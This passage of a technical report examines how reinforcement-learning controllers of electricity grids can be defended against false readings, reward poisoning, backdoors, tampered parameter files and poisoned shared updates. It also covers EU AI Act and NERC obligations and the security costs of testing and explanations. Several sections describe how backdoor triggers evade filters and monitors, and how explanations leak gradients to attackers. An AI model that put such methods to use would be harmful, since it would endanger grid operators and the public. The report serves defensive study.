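A controller that changes after it passes a test needs to be tested again. VSL, the Dutch national measurement institute, is working with European partners on a common test framework for data analysis in electricity grids. Its researchers regard the traditional one-off check of software as insufficient. Their work concerns tasks such as forecasting congestion, but the case for repeated testing is stronger for an agent that takes actions. For a network that keeps learning, the ISO/IEC draft calls for tests on both the new data and the old. An operator who retrains monthly would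 need to run the whole set of scenarios each time, and should keep some of them secret from the developers so that nobody can train the agent to pass them.

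## Defending the controller and its training

A defence against one kind of attack on a grid-control agent usually does not stop the others. For example, training an agent with false readings does not protect it from someone replacing its parameter file, and a signature on that file does nothing about false readings.

| Attack | Main defences | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| False observations | Adversarial training, plausibility checks, independent measurements | Attacks that differ from those used in training |
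| Forced outages | Adversarial training with a line-cutting adversary, N-1 checks before each action | A new adversary trained against the improved agent |
| Altered actions | Encrypted and authenticated commands | A compromised computer at either end of the link |
| Reward poisoning | Recomputed rewards, range limits, removal of influential data, worst-case optimisation | A harmful formula that passed review, or false rewards that look ordinary |
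| Backdoors | Isolated training, detection in use | Triggers that resemble normal conditions |
| Parameter attacks | Signatures, hashes, access control, clean copies | Tampering before the signature |
| Poisoned shared updates | Robust aggregation, voting | Too many dishonest participants |

Dini and colleagues note that operators typically encrypt the link that carries commands from the control centre to the generators, but are less likely to encrypt the one that carries measurements from the sensors. Authenticating the measurements would stop someone from altering them in transit, but not at the sensor itself.

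### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training exposes the agent to attacks while it learns. In principle it solves a max-min problem:

$$\max_{\theta}\,\min_{\theta'}\; J(\theta,\theta')$$

For any agent parameters $\theta$, the adversary chooses the parameters $\theta'$ that reduce the agent's expected reward the most. The solution is the $\theta$ with the highest expected reward in this worst case.

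The obvious method is to train the agent and the adversary in turns, so that each keeps adapting to the other. Pan and colleagues decided against this because earlier experiments in reinforcement learning had found that it converges slowly and doesn't make the agent more robust. They trained the line-cutting adversary once and then kept it fixed at $\theta'_0$ while the agent learned:

$$\max_{\theta}\; J(\theta,\theta'_0)$$

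This is easier to solve, but it can give a different answer. Suppose two policies survive for the following number of steps under two attacks:

| | Attack X | Attack Y |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 800 | 100 |
| Policy B | 500 | 450 |

An agent trained only against attack X will learn policy A. The max-min solution is policy B, because its worst result is 450 steps, compared with 100 for policy A.

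Pan and colleagues first trained the KAIST agent for 100 rounds without an adversary, then for another 100 with one. Starting the adversarial training from random parameters made learning difficult. The table gives mean survival in steps on the 36-substation grid, where 864 is the maximum.

| Adversary used in training | No attack | Random outages | Outages weighted by flow | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
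| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random outages | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Outages weighted by flow | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned adversary | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training against the learned adversary raised the agent's survival time under that adversary's attacks from just under four hours to almost 28. The agent also completed every attack-free scenario. Extra training alone probably doesn't explain its success on those scenarios, because the agent trained with random outages hardly improved on them.

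Training on random outages prepared the agent poorly for a deliberate attack. It lasted 24 steps against the learned adversary, compared with 46 for the original agent. With three trained models for each agent and standard errors of 8 and 10 steps, that drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign of an improvement. Even under random outages, the agent trained against the learned adversary lasted three times as long as the one trained on random outages, probably because a random outage typically overloads no lines and so teaches the agent little.

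The result is the best evidence for any defence of a topology agent, but it has two important limits. The improved agent still blacked out the grid after little more than a day on average. Pan and colleagues also tested it against the adversary it had trained with and didn't train a new one, which is like testing policy A only under attack X in the example above. A tester should train a new adversary to look for the improved agent's remaining weaknesses before relying on the figure of 333 steps.

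Training the operator and attacker together may still be worth trying. A survey by Wu and colleagues describes a voltage-control study by Veith and others in which the two learn at the same time with opposite rewards. According to the survey, this kind of training reduces a single agent's tendency to settle on a poor policy too early.

To defend against false measurements, Chung and Zhang trained one voltage controller against FGSM, which calculates the attack in a single step, and another against PGD, which refines it over several. They introduced the attacks after 1,000 of the 9,000 training episodes so that each controller could first learn the ordinary task. The violations are totals over 50 simulated days.

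| Controller | Reward without attack | Violations under FGSM | Violations under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | −7.11 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Trained against FGSM | −6.88 | 0 | 257 |
| Trained against PGD | −6.73 | 0 | 0 |

The controller trained against FGSM still had about five violations a day under PGD, although both trained controllers would have appeared safe in tests that used only FGSM. PGD, the stronger attack, is therefore the better choice for training, and testing needs an attack at least as strong.

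Zero violations is an impressive result for a controller whose voltage readings can all be wrong by twice the permitted deviation. The agent may have learned to rely less on those readings and more on its other inputs, such as battery charge and previous equipment settings. This could work well here because all the scenarios are variations on 15 daily load profiles, but it could work badly if the network developed a real voltage problem unlike any in training. The attacks in the test also had the same budget and settings as those in training, so the experiment doesn't show what a larger error or a different attack objective would do.

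Dini and colleagues retrained their frequency controllers for 100 episodes on observations altered in the most harmful direction. They then tested the retrained controllers on random errors, which they handled acceptably. Random errors are much weaker than deliberately chosen ones, so this test provides little evidence of whether the controllers could withstand the attacks they had trained on.

### Checking and limiting rewards

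Agah and colleagues found that papers on poisoned training propose defences less often than papers on false inputs do. The most direct defence is to recompute the rewards with a trusted copy of the reward code and compare them with those used in training. The simulator should write every state and action to a log that the training program cannot change, and a separate computer should recompute the rewards. Developers should also check the observations and actions used in training against the log, because some attacks alter them.

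Recomputing rewards from logged grid states works only if the log is genuine. To check the simulator, developers can replay a sample of episodes in a clean copy, using the same random seeds and the actions the agent chose. If the grid ends up in different states from those in the log, the original simulator did something other than what it recorded. When a reward comes from live field measurements, there is no true simulated state to recompute it from, so developers need independent measurements.

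A simpler defence is to reject rewards outside the range that the reward formula can produce. If normal steps on a grid earn between 0 and 60, a reward of −5,000 is obviously false. But an attacker who lowers a reward from 50 to 30 would pass this check, and the earlier example showed that such a change can be enough to make an agent favour cheap operation over survival.

When a reward falls outside the permitted range, stopping the training and raising an alarm is safer than clipping the reward to the nearest permitted value, as many training programs silently do. If an attacker subtracts 60 from the normal reward of 50 at each step, clipping turns the resulting −10 into 0, which is also the reward for a blackout, so the agent has no reason to prefer a working grid.

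*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* measures how well backdoor attacks work when every false reward must stay within the normal range. The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's chosen action. The attackers altered between 0.1% and 10% of the training steps, depending on the task.

| Task | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | New attack designed for the limit |
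|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 22.5% | 55.6% | 100% |
| Frogger | 4.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Pacman | 13.5% | 11.3% | 100% |
| Breakout | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Defending a computer network | 5.6% | 0.1% | 93.2% |
| Merging on a motorway | 1.2% | 1.5% | 61.6% |
| Steering a robot car | 54.0% | 87.0% | 100% |

A range limit is easy to add and defeats older attacks in several tasks, so there is little reason to leave it out. However, the new attack bypassed it in most tasks, and the limit made almost no difference in Breakout, where a single wrong action rarely matters. A quiet grid may resemble Breakout, since many actions are harmless there.

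Gunn and colleagues protect their energy-pricing agent by removing the trajectories that most influence the learning step. This works best against the compromised controllers that can stop the learning altogether, which are those that report very large steps in the wrong direction. Compromised controllers that report steps of normal size are harder to detect, but a few of them slow the learning only slightly.

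On a transmission grid, this defence might remove data on blackouts and rare outages, because these events can have a very large influence on the policy. An agent that never learns from them will be fragile. Developers should check what the filter removes before they accept the result.

Developers who discover poisoning only after training may be able to remove its effects without starting again. *TrajDeleter* (2024) does this for agents that learn from stored data. Altering the actions in 5% of the data reduced performance by 37.0%, 7.0% and 18.8% on three tasks. After the method removed the influence of the altered trajectories, the agents performed as well as ones retrained from scratch on clean data. However, someone has to identify the poisoned trajectories first.

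### Planning for the worst true reward

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the rewards may be false and look for the policy that does best under the worst true rewards consistent with them. Their attacker changes the rewards just enough to put a chosen policy ahead of the alternatives by a margin $\epsilon$. This leaves the closest alternatives exactly $\epsilon$ behind, which gives the defender a clue to how the rewards were changed.

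In the earlier two-action example, the attacker changed the rewards for actions A and B from 1.0 and 0.8 to 0.89 and 0.91, which put B ahead by 0.02. A defender who knows that the margin is 0.02 can infer that the true rewards are $0.89+\alpha$ for A and $0.91-\alpha$ for B, where $\alpha$ is zero or more. If the agent takes action A with probability $p$, its true average reward is

$$p(0.89+\alpha)+(1-p)(0.91-\alpha) = 0.91-0.02p+(2p-1)\alpha$$

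If $p$ is below one half, a large $\alpha$ can make the agent's reward arbitrarily low. At one half, the reward does not depend on $\alpha$, and the agent is certain to earn 0.90. A higher $p$ lowers the guaranteed reward. The defended agent therefore takes each action half the time. By comparison, an agent that trusts the poisoned rewards earns 0.80, and one with the true rewards earns 1.0.

In a four-state example from the paper, the best policy scored 0.34 on the true rewards, the attacker's policy −0.42 and the defended policy 0.03, so the defence recovered more than half of the reward lost to the attack.

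The defender rarely knows the margin, so has to assume an upper limit for it. If that limit is below 0.02 in the two-action example, the agent always takes B and has no protection. If nobody attacked and B really is better by 0.02, a limit of 0.02 or more makes the agent take the worse action, A, half the time. An attacker can also defeat the defence by choosing a margin above the limit, although this requires larger changes to the rewards.

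*Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, by Nika, Singla and Radanovic, addresses part of this problem by treating it as a game over many rounds, in which the defender learns what limit to use while the attacker adapts. The defender's total shortfall relative to the best fixed choice in hindsight grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks. But a grid operator may not be able to tolerate many rounds of learning from successful attacks.

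Banihashem and colleagues' method also needs a small, finite set of states and a known model of how actions change them. A grid has far too many states for this. Dispatchers would probably also object to a controller that chooses at random between two switching actions. For now, the method is more useful for understanding what can be inferred from poisoned rewards than for running a grid.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) gives a test for whether an attacker can poison a given learning problem, which could help designers before training starts. The test applies to problems where rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, so it doesn't directly cover neural-network agents on a grid. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) applies adversarial training to rewards. Its agent trains against a simulated reward attacker and learns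 to adapt when someone corrupts its rewards during use. This defence helps only a controller that still receives rewards after training.

### Protecting the parameter file

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, often 256 bits long. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different hash, and there is no known practical way to make another file with the same hash as an approved one. The operator stores the hash of the approved parameter file. Before loading a parameter file, the controller calculates the file's hash and does not start if it differs from the stored one.

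An attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace a hash stored next to it. The person who approves the policy should therefore sign the hash with a private key kept on another machine. The controller needs only the matching public key, which can verify a signature but not create one. The signed package should include the activation threshold, the list of permitted actions and the constants that rescale the measurements, because changing any of these can change the agent's decisions. The check also has to be turned on, and it was off on the damaged controllers in Poland.

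Checking the weight file at start-up doesn't detect bits that change in memory later, so the controller can also hash the copy in memory before every decision. A policy with 100,000 four-byte weights takes 400 kilobytes, which an ordinary processor can hash in milliseconds, and a topology agent has five minutes per step. An attacker with full control of the machine could disable this check, so a separate computer should monitor whether the check is still running.

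Access control limits who can change, sign or read the parameters. The engineer who trains a policy shouldn't be able to approve it alone, and the training machine shouldn't hold the signing key. Restricting read access also makes white-box attacks harder to prepare. At least one verified clean copy of the parameters should be kept offline, where an intruder on the network can't overwrite it.

Signatures and hashes don't show that the approved policy was clean. If a supplier's employee plants a backdoor before the supplier signs the file, the signature will still be valid when the operator verifies it, because the file hasn't changed since it was signed. If someone instead makes the kind of edit described in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* after the file is signed, the hash will no longer match.

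Operators can also ask suppliers to sign the files from earlier stages, including the training code, simulator, data and random seeds. This narrows the period in which someone could tamper unnoticed, but it cannot prove that the first signed version was clean. A second team can also repeat the training on separate machines. Parallel calculations on GPUs may make two untampered runs differ slightly, so the teams should compare the policies' behavior rather than their hashes. If both teams use the same poisoned software package, both policies may contain a backdoor.

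### Combining updates from several sites

Signatures are not enough for a policy that several sites train together, because a dishonest site can sign its own harmful update. Robust aggregation limits how much any one update can change the result. Suppose five sites propose the following changes to one weight:

$$0.9,\quad 1.0,\quad 1.0,\quad 1.1,\quad -19$$

The average is −3, so a single site has reversed the direction of learning. The median is 1.0. A trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging, gives 0.97.

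Both methods treat each weight separately, so an attacker can make many small changes that each look normal but are harmful together. The aggregation rule that failed in Fang and colleagues' pole-balancing experiment also compares the direction and size of each whole update with the median update. The server then combines the accepted updates with one it calculates from its own experience.

In that experiment, voting between separately trained policies restored full performance only when each group used a robust aggregation rule internally. With plain averaging inside the groups, the shared controller remained vulnerable, because nine malicious participants spread over five groups can easily end up with at least one in every group. The vote then has no majority of uncompromised groups.

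Voting may also offer less protection in topology control than in simple games. If the leading action has $v_1$ votes and the next has $v_2$, the guarantee covers roughly $(v_1-v_2)/2$ malicious participants, rounded down. If several switching actions would relieve the same overload, five policies might split their votes 2–1–1–1, and the guarantee would cover none. The policies would be more likely to agree if they chose from a short list of approved topologies.

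Pan and colleagues suggest that combining policies could also help against forced outages. The NANYANG agent, which chooses between the actions of two agents, lasted longer than the KAIST agent under the strongest transferred attack. They didn't test whether combining policies was the reason.

### Looking for a backdoor

Backdoor detection methods check for the trigger, unusual activity inside the neural network, or unusual behaviour by the controller. Each requires some baseline for what is normal.

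In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) tested a method that filters each observation to remove anything unlike clean data. In the game Breakout, it removed a white square used as a trigger in the corner of the screen, but failed when the trigger was a missing tile, which looked like part of the game. Filtering took several days, longer than training the agent. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* reports that filtering reduced one attack's success rate to 18%, but failed when the attacker designed the trigger to evade the filter.

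Vyas and colleagues then monitored the network itself. They recorded the activity of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes of a small navigation game and raised an alarm when too many neurons were outside their usual range. The best version detected 92% of the episodes with a trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of those without one. However, they chose that version from nine monitors, each tried with 80 alarm thresholds, by using episodes that contained the trigger. An operator who doesn't know the trigger can't do that, so the monitor would probably perform worse in practice.

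An operator who cannot see inside a supplier's policy can monitor its behaviour instead. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) fits a statistical model to the agent's observations and actions in a clean environment. The model's uncertainty rises when the agent later acts unlike it did before, and the system can block that action before it takes effect. The method's AUROC averaged about 0.86 across seven games, meaning that a randomly chosen step affected by a backdoor had about an 86% chance of looking more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal step, compared with 50% for guessing.

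Monitoring an agent for unusual behaviour is useful but far from reliable, especially on a grid. An unfamiliar storm could make an agent with no backdoor look suspicious. If a backdoor's trigger is an ordinary condition such as high demand, and the supposedly clean data include high-demand evenings, the monitor may learn the backdoor as normal behaviour. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) looks for shifts in how often the agent chooses each action, and doesn't require retraining. Such a method would have very little evidence of a backdoor that changes one action a month.

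To find a backdoor's trigger before it causes harm, *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) simulates many sequences of moves by an opponent and looks for those that make the policy perform badly. A grid version could search through outages and demand patterns in a simulator, and might find accidental weaknesses as well as backdoors. But the search depends on the starting state and covers only the sequences it has time to try, so an operator cannot conclude that the policy is clean if the search finds nothing.

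### Checks and fallbacks outside the policy

A separate safety system can stop a bad action without knowing whether it came from a false reading, a poisoned reward or a changed weight. Zetto and colleagues conclude that reliable topology control requires rules based on knowledge of the grid as well as reinforcement learning. They also found that searching through simulated actions without guidance from a learned policy can make training more efficient. Such a search may also help defend the controller, because poisoned parameters cannot steer it away from a good action.

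A simulation check can catch actions that violate the N-1 rule if it also simulates the loss of each important line after the action. But any simulation check can fail if it starts from false measurements. Suppose two identical parallel lines carry 55 megawatts each, and each has a limit of 100. An attacker makes both readings 10% too low, so the agent sees 49.5. If the agent proposes opening one line, the simulation predicts 99 megawatts on the other, so the check allows the action. The remaining line then actually carries 110 megawatts and is overloaded.

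Hard limits can restrict the agent to a list of approved switches, cap the number of switches per hour or forbid certain lines from being open together. False readings of line loadings can't get around a cap on switching, because the cap doesn't depend on them, but they can defeat a rule such as "never open a line when its neighbour is above 80%". Limits on actions also don't help when the agent fails to act, so the safety system needs its own overload alarm, based on measurements the agent doesn't use.

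When a check fails, a conventional controller can take over. Chung and Zhang describe an earlier voltage-control scheme that calculates settings from historical and forecast data and switches to local settings when an attack compromises the system. This design is sensible because the fallback doesn't need the suspect data. A conventional controller that reads the same false line loadings as the learned agent would protect the grid much less. The fallback must also be good enough to run the grid. Testers should trigger it deliberately and repeatedly, because an attacker might do the same.

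Handing control to a dispatcher has the same weakness if every screen shows the false values. The dispatcher needs at least a few measurements that reach the control room by another route, such as separate meters on the most important lines or readings from the neighbouring grid operator. In the example with two parallel lines, one independent meter showing 55 megawatts instead of 49.5 would be enough reason to question the switch. The agent should then leave the line closed until staff find out which reading is wrong.

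## The security costs of requiring robustness

Some measures that make a grid-control agent more robust also help attackers. For example, thorough testing gives more people copies of the policy, and keeping the policy up to date means reopening its training. Researchers have measured few of these effects on agents that control a grid, so the evidence for most of them is reasoning and simple arithmetic.

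### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Robustness here means coping with errors and faults. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15*, the European Commission's online copy of the text, mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

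The cybersecurity part of Article 15 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. This wording arguably leaves out dishonest employees, since an engineer with permission to edit the reward code isn't unauthorised and may not be a third party. Operators should test for insider attacks whether or not Article 15 requires it.

The Act gives no figures for how large a false reading an agent must withstand or how often it may fail. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) draws on machine-learning research to examine how hard the provisions are to apply, partly to help the people who will write the standards and benchmarks. Until those exist, a supplier and an operator may disagree about what "appropriate" means.

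In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties for high-risk uses such as electricity supply from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a supplier that lawfully installs one agent in November 2027 could keep selling the same design for years without meeting Article 15.

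The same regulation confirms that a product meeting the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on products with digital elements, also meets the cybersecurity part of Article 15, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers those requirements. The supplier still has to show separately that the agent copes with errors and faults.

### Which grid controllers are high-risk

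The EU AI Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But a grid controller is high-risk only if it is a "safety component" in the supply of electricity. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the company using it must also have been designated a critical entity by its government. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that the same controller could therefore be high-risk at a national transmission operator and unregulated at a small local network.

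The Commission's draft defines a safety component narrowly, as an AI system that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. This excludes systems that only inform staff or improve efficiency. But the draft predates the July amendment, under which a system qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure may endanger them. The amendment excludes systems used only for optimisation or automation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

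An agent that operates circuit breakers by itself should qualify as high-risk under the amended law, even if its supplier calls it an optimiser, because a wrong switch can start a cascading failure. An advisory agent is harder to classify. The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* gives as a high-risk example a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution and grid stability, but excludes one that detects them for a human operator to check. These descriptions are so close that a supplier could probably choose whichever suited it.

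The examples also exclude a system that warns the control room of coming outages, because a wrong warning doesn't itself cause an outage. This reasoning applies less well to an agent that recommends switching actions. A dispatcher who follows bad advice may cause an overload, which is a good reason to treat such an agent as high-risk.

Under the draft, the assessment should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. Protective relays stop an overloaded line from being damaged, but they don't keep customers supplied, and their disconnections can spread a cascade. A supplier could still argue that they are such a backup. A good enough backup could take the agent out of Article 15 and so remove the legal duty to test for poisoned training. The operator should run those tests anyway, since a backup that uses the same false measurements may fail at the same time as the agent.

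### Electricity rules and official guidance

Cybersecurity law for the electricity sector applies to an operator whether or not its agent is high-risk. In the EU, the NIS2 Directive (2022/2555) requires transmission operators, among others, to manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. The network code on cybersecurity (Delegated Regulation 2024/1366) adds repeated risk assessments and minimum controls for companies whose failure could disrupt electricity flows between countries.

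In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory Critical Infrastructure Protection standards. These require operators of important control systems to authorise software changes, check where new software came from, and assess new security patches at least every 35 days. Operators then have another 35 days to install an applicable patch or write a plan for limiting the risk without it.

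These rules mostly protect the computers around the policy. An operator should list the parameter file as software, so that nobody can replace it without authorisation. But none of these rules sets a test for whether a learned policy withstands false readings.

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies published non-binding guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It advises operators to understand the AI they use, consider whether a process needs it, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and a fail-safe.

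### Protection against one attack may expose another

Training a power-grid controller to resist attacks evidently doesn't have to worsen its performance when there is no attack, though people often assume it must. In simulated grids, the agents that Pan and colleagues trained against attackers did at least as well without an attack as the original agents, and so did those trained by Chung and Zhang. These are only two studies, and neither included tests under conditions very different from those in training.

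It is more plausible that training against one attack makes a controller more vulnerable to another, though the evidence for this is mostly reasoning. Suppose a voltage controller estimates the state of the network by giving a weight of 0.8 to a voltage reading and 0.2 to a value inferred from battery data. An error of 0.10 in the voltage reading shifts the estimate by 0.08. Adversarial training on false voltages might reverse the weights, so that the same error shifts the estimate by only 0.02. But an error of 0.10 in the inferred value would then shift it by 0.08, four times as much as before. The training would have moved the weakness to the battery data, which may be less well protected.

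Training against false readings can also conflict with training against forced outages. When a line goes out, the loadings of neighbouring lines jump within one step. An agent that has learned to distrust sudden jumps will be slow to respond to a real one.

Developers can reduce both problems by training the agent on false voltages, false battery data and real outages in the same run. They can also give the agent the status of each circuit breaker from a separate source, which helps it tell an outage from a false reading. Testers should report the result for each attack separately, because an average could hide a decline in robustness to one of them.

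### An agent that ignores a 10% error can miss an overload

Tjhay and colleagues count how often an agent changes its action when its readings are off by up to 10%. They don't propose a pass mark, and no law requires one. An operator might still want to require that the action never change.

Requiring an agent to act on a manipulated reading as it would on the true one would be dangerous. A line at 95% of its limit appears to be at 104.5% when the reading is 10% too high. If the agent must respond to that reading as it would to 95%, it must also do so when the line really is at 104.5%, because it can't distinguish the two cases. An agent that waits at 95% will then ignore a real overload.

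If the rule applies at every loading, the agent can never change its action. A line at 50% must get the same response as one at 55%, which must get the same response as one at 60.5%. After eight of these 10% increases, the loading is 107%, and the agent must still respond as it did at 50%.

Moving the activation threshold doesn't solve the problem either. In the table, the attacker can raise or lower any reading by up to 10%.

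| Activation threshold | Highest actual loading that a low reading can hide | Lowest actual loading at which a high reading triggers the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | just under 109% | 89% |
| 90% | just under 100% | 82% |

Lowering the threshold to 90% stops the attacker from hiding overloads. But the attacker can then make the agent switch when the line is at only 82% of its limit, and unnecessary switching makes the grid less secure. The operator also loses some of the line's capacity on ordinary days, because the agent intervenes earlier.

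A better requirement prescribes an action only where the right one is clear. With a threshold of 98% and a 10% budget, the operator can demand that the agent always wait below 89% and always act above 109%. Between those values, the tester should accept any action that keeps the grid safe, for example by preventing any line from staying overloaded for more than one step.

If independent meters limited the undetected error to 2%, the uncertain range would shrink to between 96% and 100%. Tjhay and colleagues also measure how often disturbing each input changes the agent's action, and the operator could use the results to decide which lines should get a second meter first. The resulting ranking of lines would be just as useful to an attacker, so the operator should keep it confidential.

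### Retraining reopens the training system

A policy trained before a large wind farm opened has never encountered the power flows the wind farm causes, so there is good reason to retrain it. But each training run is another chance for someone to alter the reward, and installing the new version gives someone a reason to write to the location where the controller's parameters are stored. No study has measured how much this matters for grid agents. As an illustration, if staff had a 1% chance of missing tampering in each run, monthly retraining for five years would give them a 45% chance of missing it at least once.

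Retraining also makes hash checks less useful as an alarm. A frozen policy's hash never changes, so any difference signals a problem. Monthly retraining legitimately changes the hash 12 times a year, so operators may mistake an attacker's file replacement for routine maintenance if it happens on the evening of an update.

The feedback loops described in Article 15 give attackers another way to influence a controller. If an agent opens a certain line on most windy evenings, the operating records will contain few windy evenings with the line closed, and the next version will learn little from them about keeping it closed. An attacker who keeps provoking unnecessary switches could therefore influence the next policy without access to the training computer.

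Most of this risk comes from parts of the training that don't need to change. An operator can update the network model and the demand and generation data while locking the reward code and the list of permitted actions, and require separate approval to change either. Training only in simulation also keeps false field measurements out of the reward. The new version can then run beside the old one for a few weeks, making recommendations that nobody follows, while engineers examine the cases where the two disagree. This delays the update, and it won't reveal a backdoor whose trigger never appears in those weeks.

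### Testers need the attacker's tools

The most demanding tests use the policy's own parameters and produce trained adversaries and sets of false readings that are known to work. If an outside tester's laptop holds all of this, anyone who steals it gets a complete attack. Nobody has measured how often that happens, so this risk is also inferred.

The harm from disclosing a controller's details depends on how much secrecy was protecting it. The experiments suggest that secrecy gives some protection, but only a limited amount, because attacks developed against one agent often harm others. Chen and colleagues also published their simulation testbed and attack examples for other researchers to use, so an attacker can get general attack methods without stealing anything. The secrets worth keeping are the parameters of the installed policy, which make an attack stronger, and the results that show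 where the policy fails.

An operator should allow outside testing even if this makes its controller less secret, because an undiscovered weakness is probably a bigger risk than a well-guarded copy of the policy. The testers can run their software on an isolated machine at the operator's site and leave everything there when they finish. The operator can publish the failure rates and perturbation budgets without revealing which meters the successful attacks used.

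The law gives only limited help in arranging this. For electricity, the AI Act lets providers assess high-risk systems themselves, without an independent body, so an operator that wants outside testers has to require them in its contract. Under the amended Act, a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide, but this duty doesn't apply to most free and open-source components. A supplier that builds its agent with public packages can't demand help from the volunteers who maintain them and has to check the code itself.

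The operator can also limit what it tells suppliers. The European Commission notes that a critical entity buying a system can require compliance with the high-risk rules without revealing that its government has designated it as critical.

### Three false alarms a day

A detector that wrongly flags only 1% of normal steps can still add noticeably to a dispatcher's work. An agent that checks its inputs every five minutes makes 288 checks a day, so the detector raises $288 \times 0.01 \approx 2.9$ false alarms a day, or about 1,050 a year. If each one takes a dispatcher 20 minutes to investigate, investigating them takes almost an hour a day.

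If there is one hour-long attack a year and the detector flags 90% of the affected steps, that adds about 11 correct alarms to the 1,050 false ones, so about 1% of all alarms are real. Staff who learn this from experience will start to dismiss alarms. An attacker could also cause alarms on purpose, to wear the staff down or to force the controller onto its fallback.

The 1% rate is an assumption, but not a harsh one. The best backdoor monitor that Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis tried had a rate of 3%, though that was per episode of a small game.

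Requiring two alarms in a row greatly reduces false alarms if the errors are independent. The chance that two given consecutive checks are both wrong is then 0.01%, which gives one false alarm about every 35 days. But the requirement delays detection by five minutes and misses some attacks, because a detector that catches 90% of affected steps catches only 81% of pairs. In the random faults that Tjhay and colleagues simulate, an error lasts six steps on average, but one in six lasts a single step and would never cause a second alarm. False alarms on a real grid would also cluster, since a storm can make every reading look unusual for hours, so the improvement would be smaller than calculated here.

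Another option is to run the detector only when the agent proposes a switch. At 29 switches a day, a 1% error rate gives about two false alarms a week. The detector would then miss any attack that makes the agent wait, so the operator would still need an independent overload alarm.

The detector may also fall under the AI Act. In the Commission's draft, an AI system used solely for cybersecurity is not a safety component, but one that supervises another system's safety function is. A learned monitor that only alerts security staff is therefore probably outside the high-risk class, while one that blocks the agent's switching actions may be inside it. This could lead operators to choose the alert-only monitor even though it is weaker.

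### Explanations are useful to attackers too

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for people to oversee them, and a dispatcher who can't see why an agent recommends a switching action will struggle to reject a bad one. But if an explanation shows which measurements mattered most, an attacker could use it to choose which ones to falsify.

Researchers have measured this effect on other learned systems in the electricity sector. In *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, Sánchez Collado (2026) attacked programs in realistic test installations, including ones that detect network intrusions and ones that classify disturbances in the electricity supply. Explanations helped the attacker choose effective changes to the inputs, poison training data efficiently and copy the model. These programs classify data and don't control equipment, so the results show that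 the danger exists but not how large it would be for a grid-control agent.

The earlier agent that watches two line loadings shows how much an explanation can reveal. It acts when $g = 3x_1 - 2x_2 - 1.10$ is positive. Suppose the screen shows how much each reading contributed compared with a typical loading of 0.50. With loadings of 0.95 and 0.80, the contributions are

$$3(0.95-0.50)=1.35 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -2(0.80-0.50)=-0.60$$

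An attacker who knows the readings and the typical loading can recover the weights, 3 and −2, without querying the policy, by dividing 1.35 by 0.45 and −0.60 by 0.30. Those weights are the gradient that FGSM needs. An explanation of a neural network's output reveals only an approximate gradient, but an attacker mainly needs the right signs.

Even a confidence score can help an attacker who estimates the gradient by making small changes to the readings. If the agent displays its confidence to three decimal places, the attacker can see the effect of each change. Showing only "high", "medium" or "low" hides most of these effects. An attacker could still search for the point where "high" becomes "medium", so this slows the attack but doesn't prevent it.

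Dispatchers may be better served by explanations that reveal little about the policy. "Opening this line should reduce the loading of its neighbour from 103% to 88%" describes the effect on the grid, and the dispatcher can check it with an ordinary power-flow tool. Engineers who investigate the policy need the detailed contributions, but these can stay on a separate system with restricted access. Sánchez Collado also tested a moving target defence, which changes a system so that what an attacker has learned about it goes out of date. Spreading importance over more inputs made an intrusion detector considerably more robust with little downside. It is unclear whether this works for a controller, because a line's own loading will always matter more than most other readings.

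### Approval can hold up a security fix

If every change to a controller requires a new assessment, one with a dangerous weakness may stay in use until the fix has been assessed. This is an inference from how approval works, and no study has measured the delay for a grid agent.

The simulations needn't take long. Suppose an operator requires 299 week-long scenarios for each of ten attacks, or about 6 million steps in total. At a tenth of a second per step, they would take a week on one processor and less than two hours on a hundred. Most of the delay is likely to come from documentation, sign-off and finding a quiet period to install the update.

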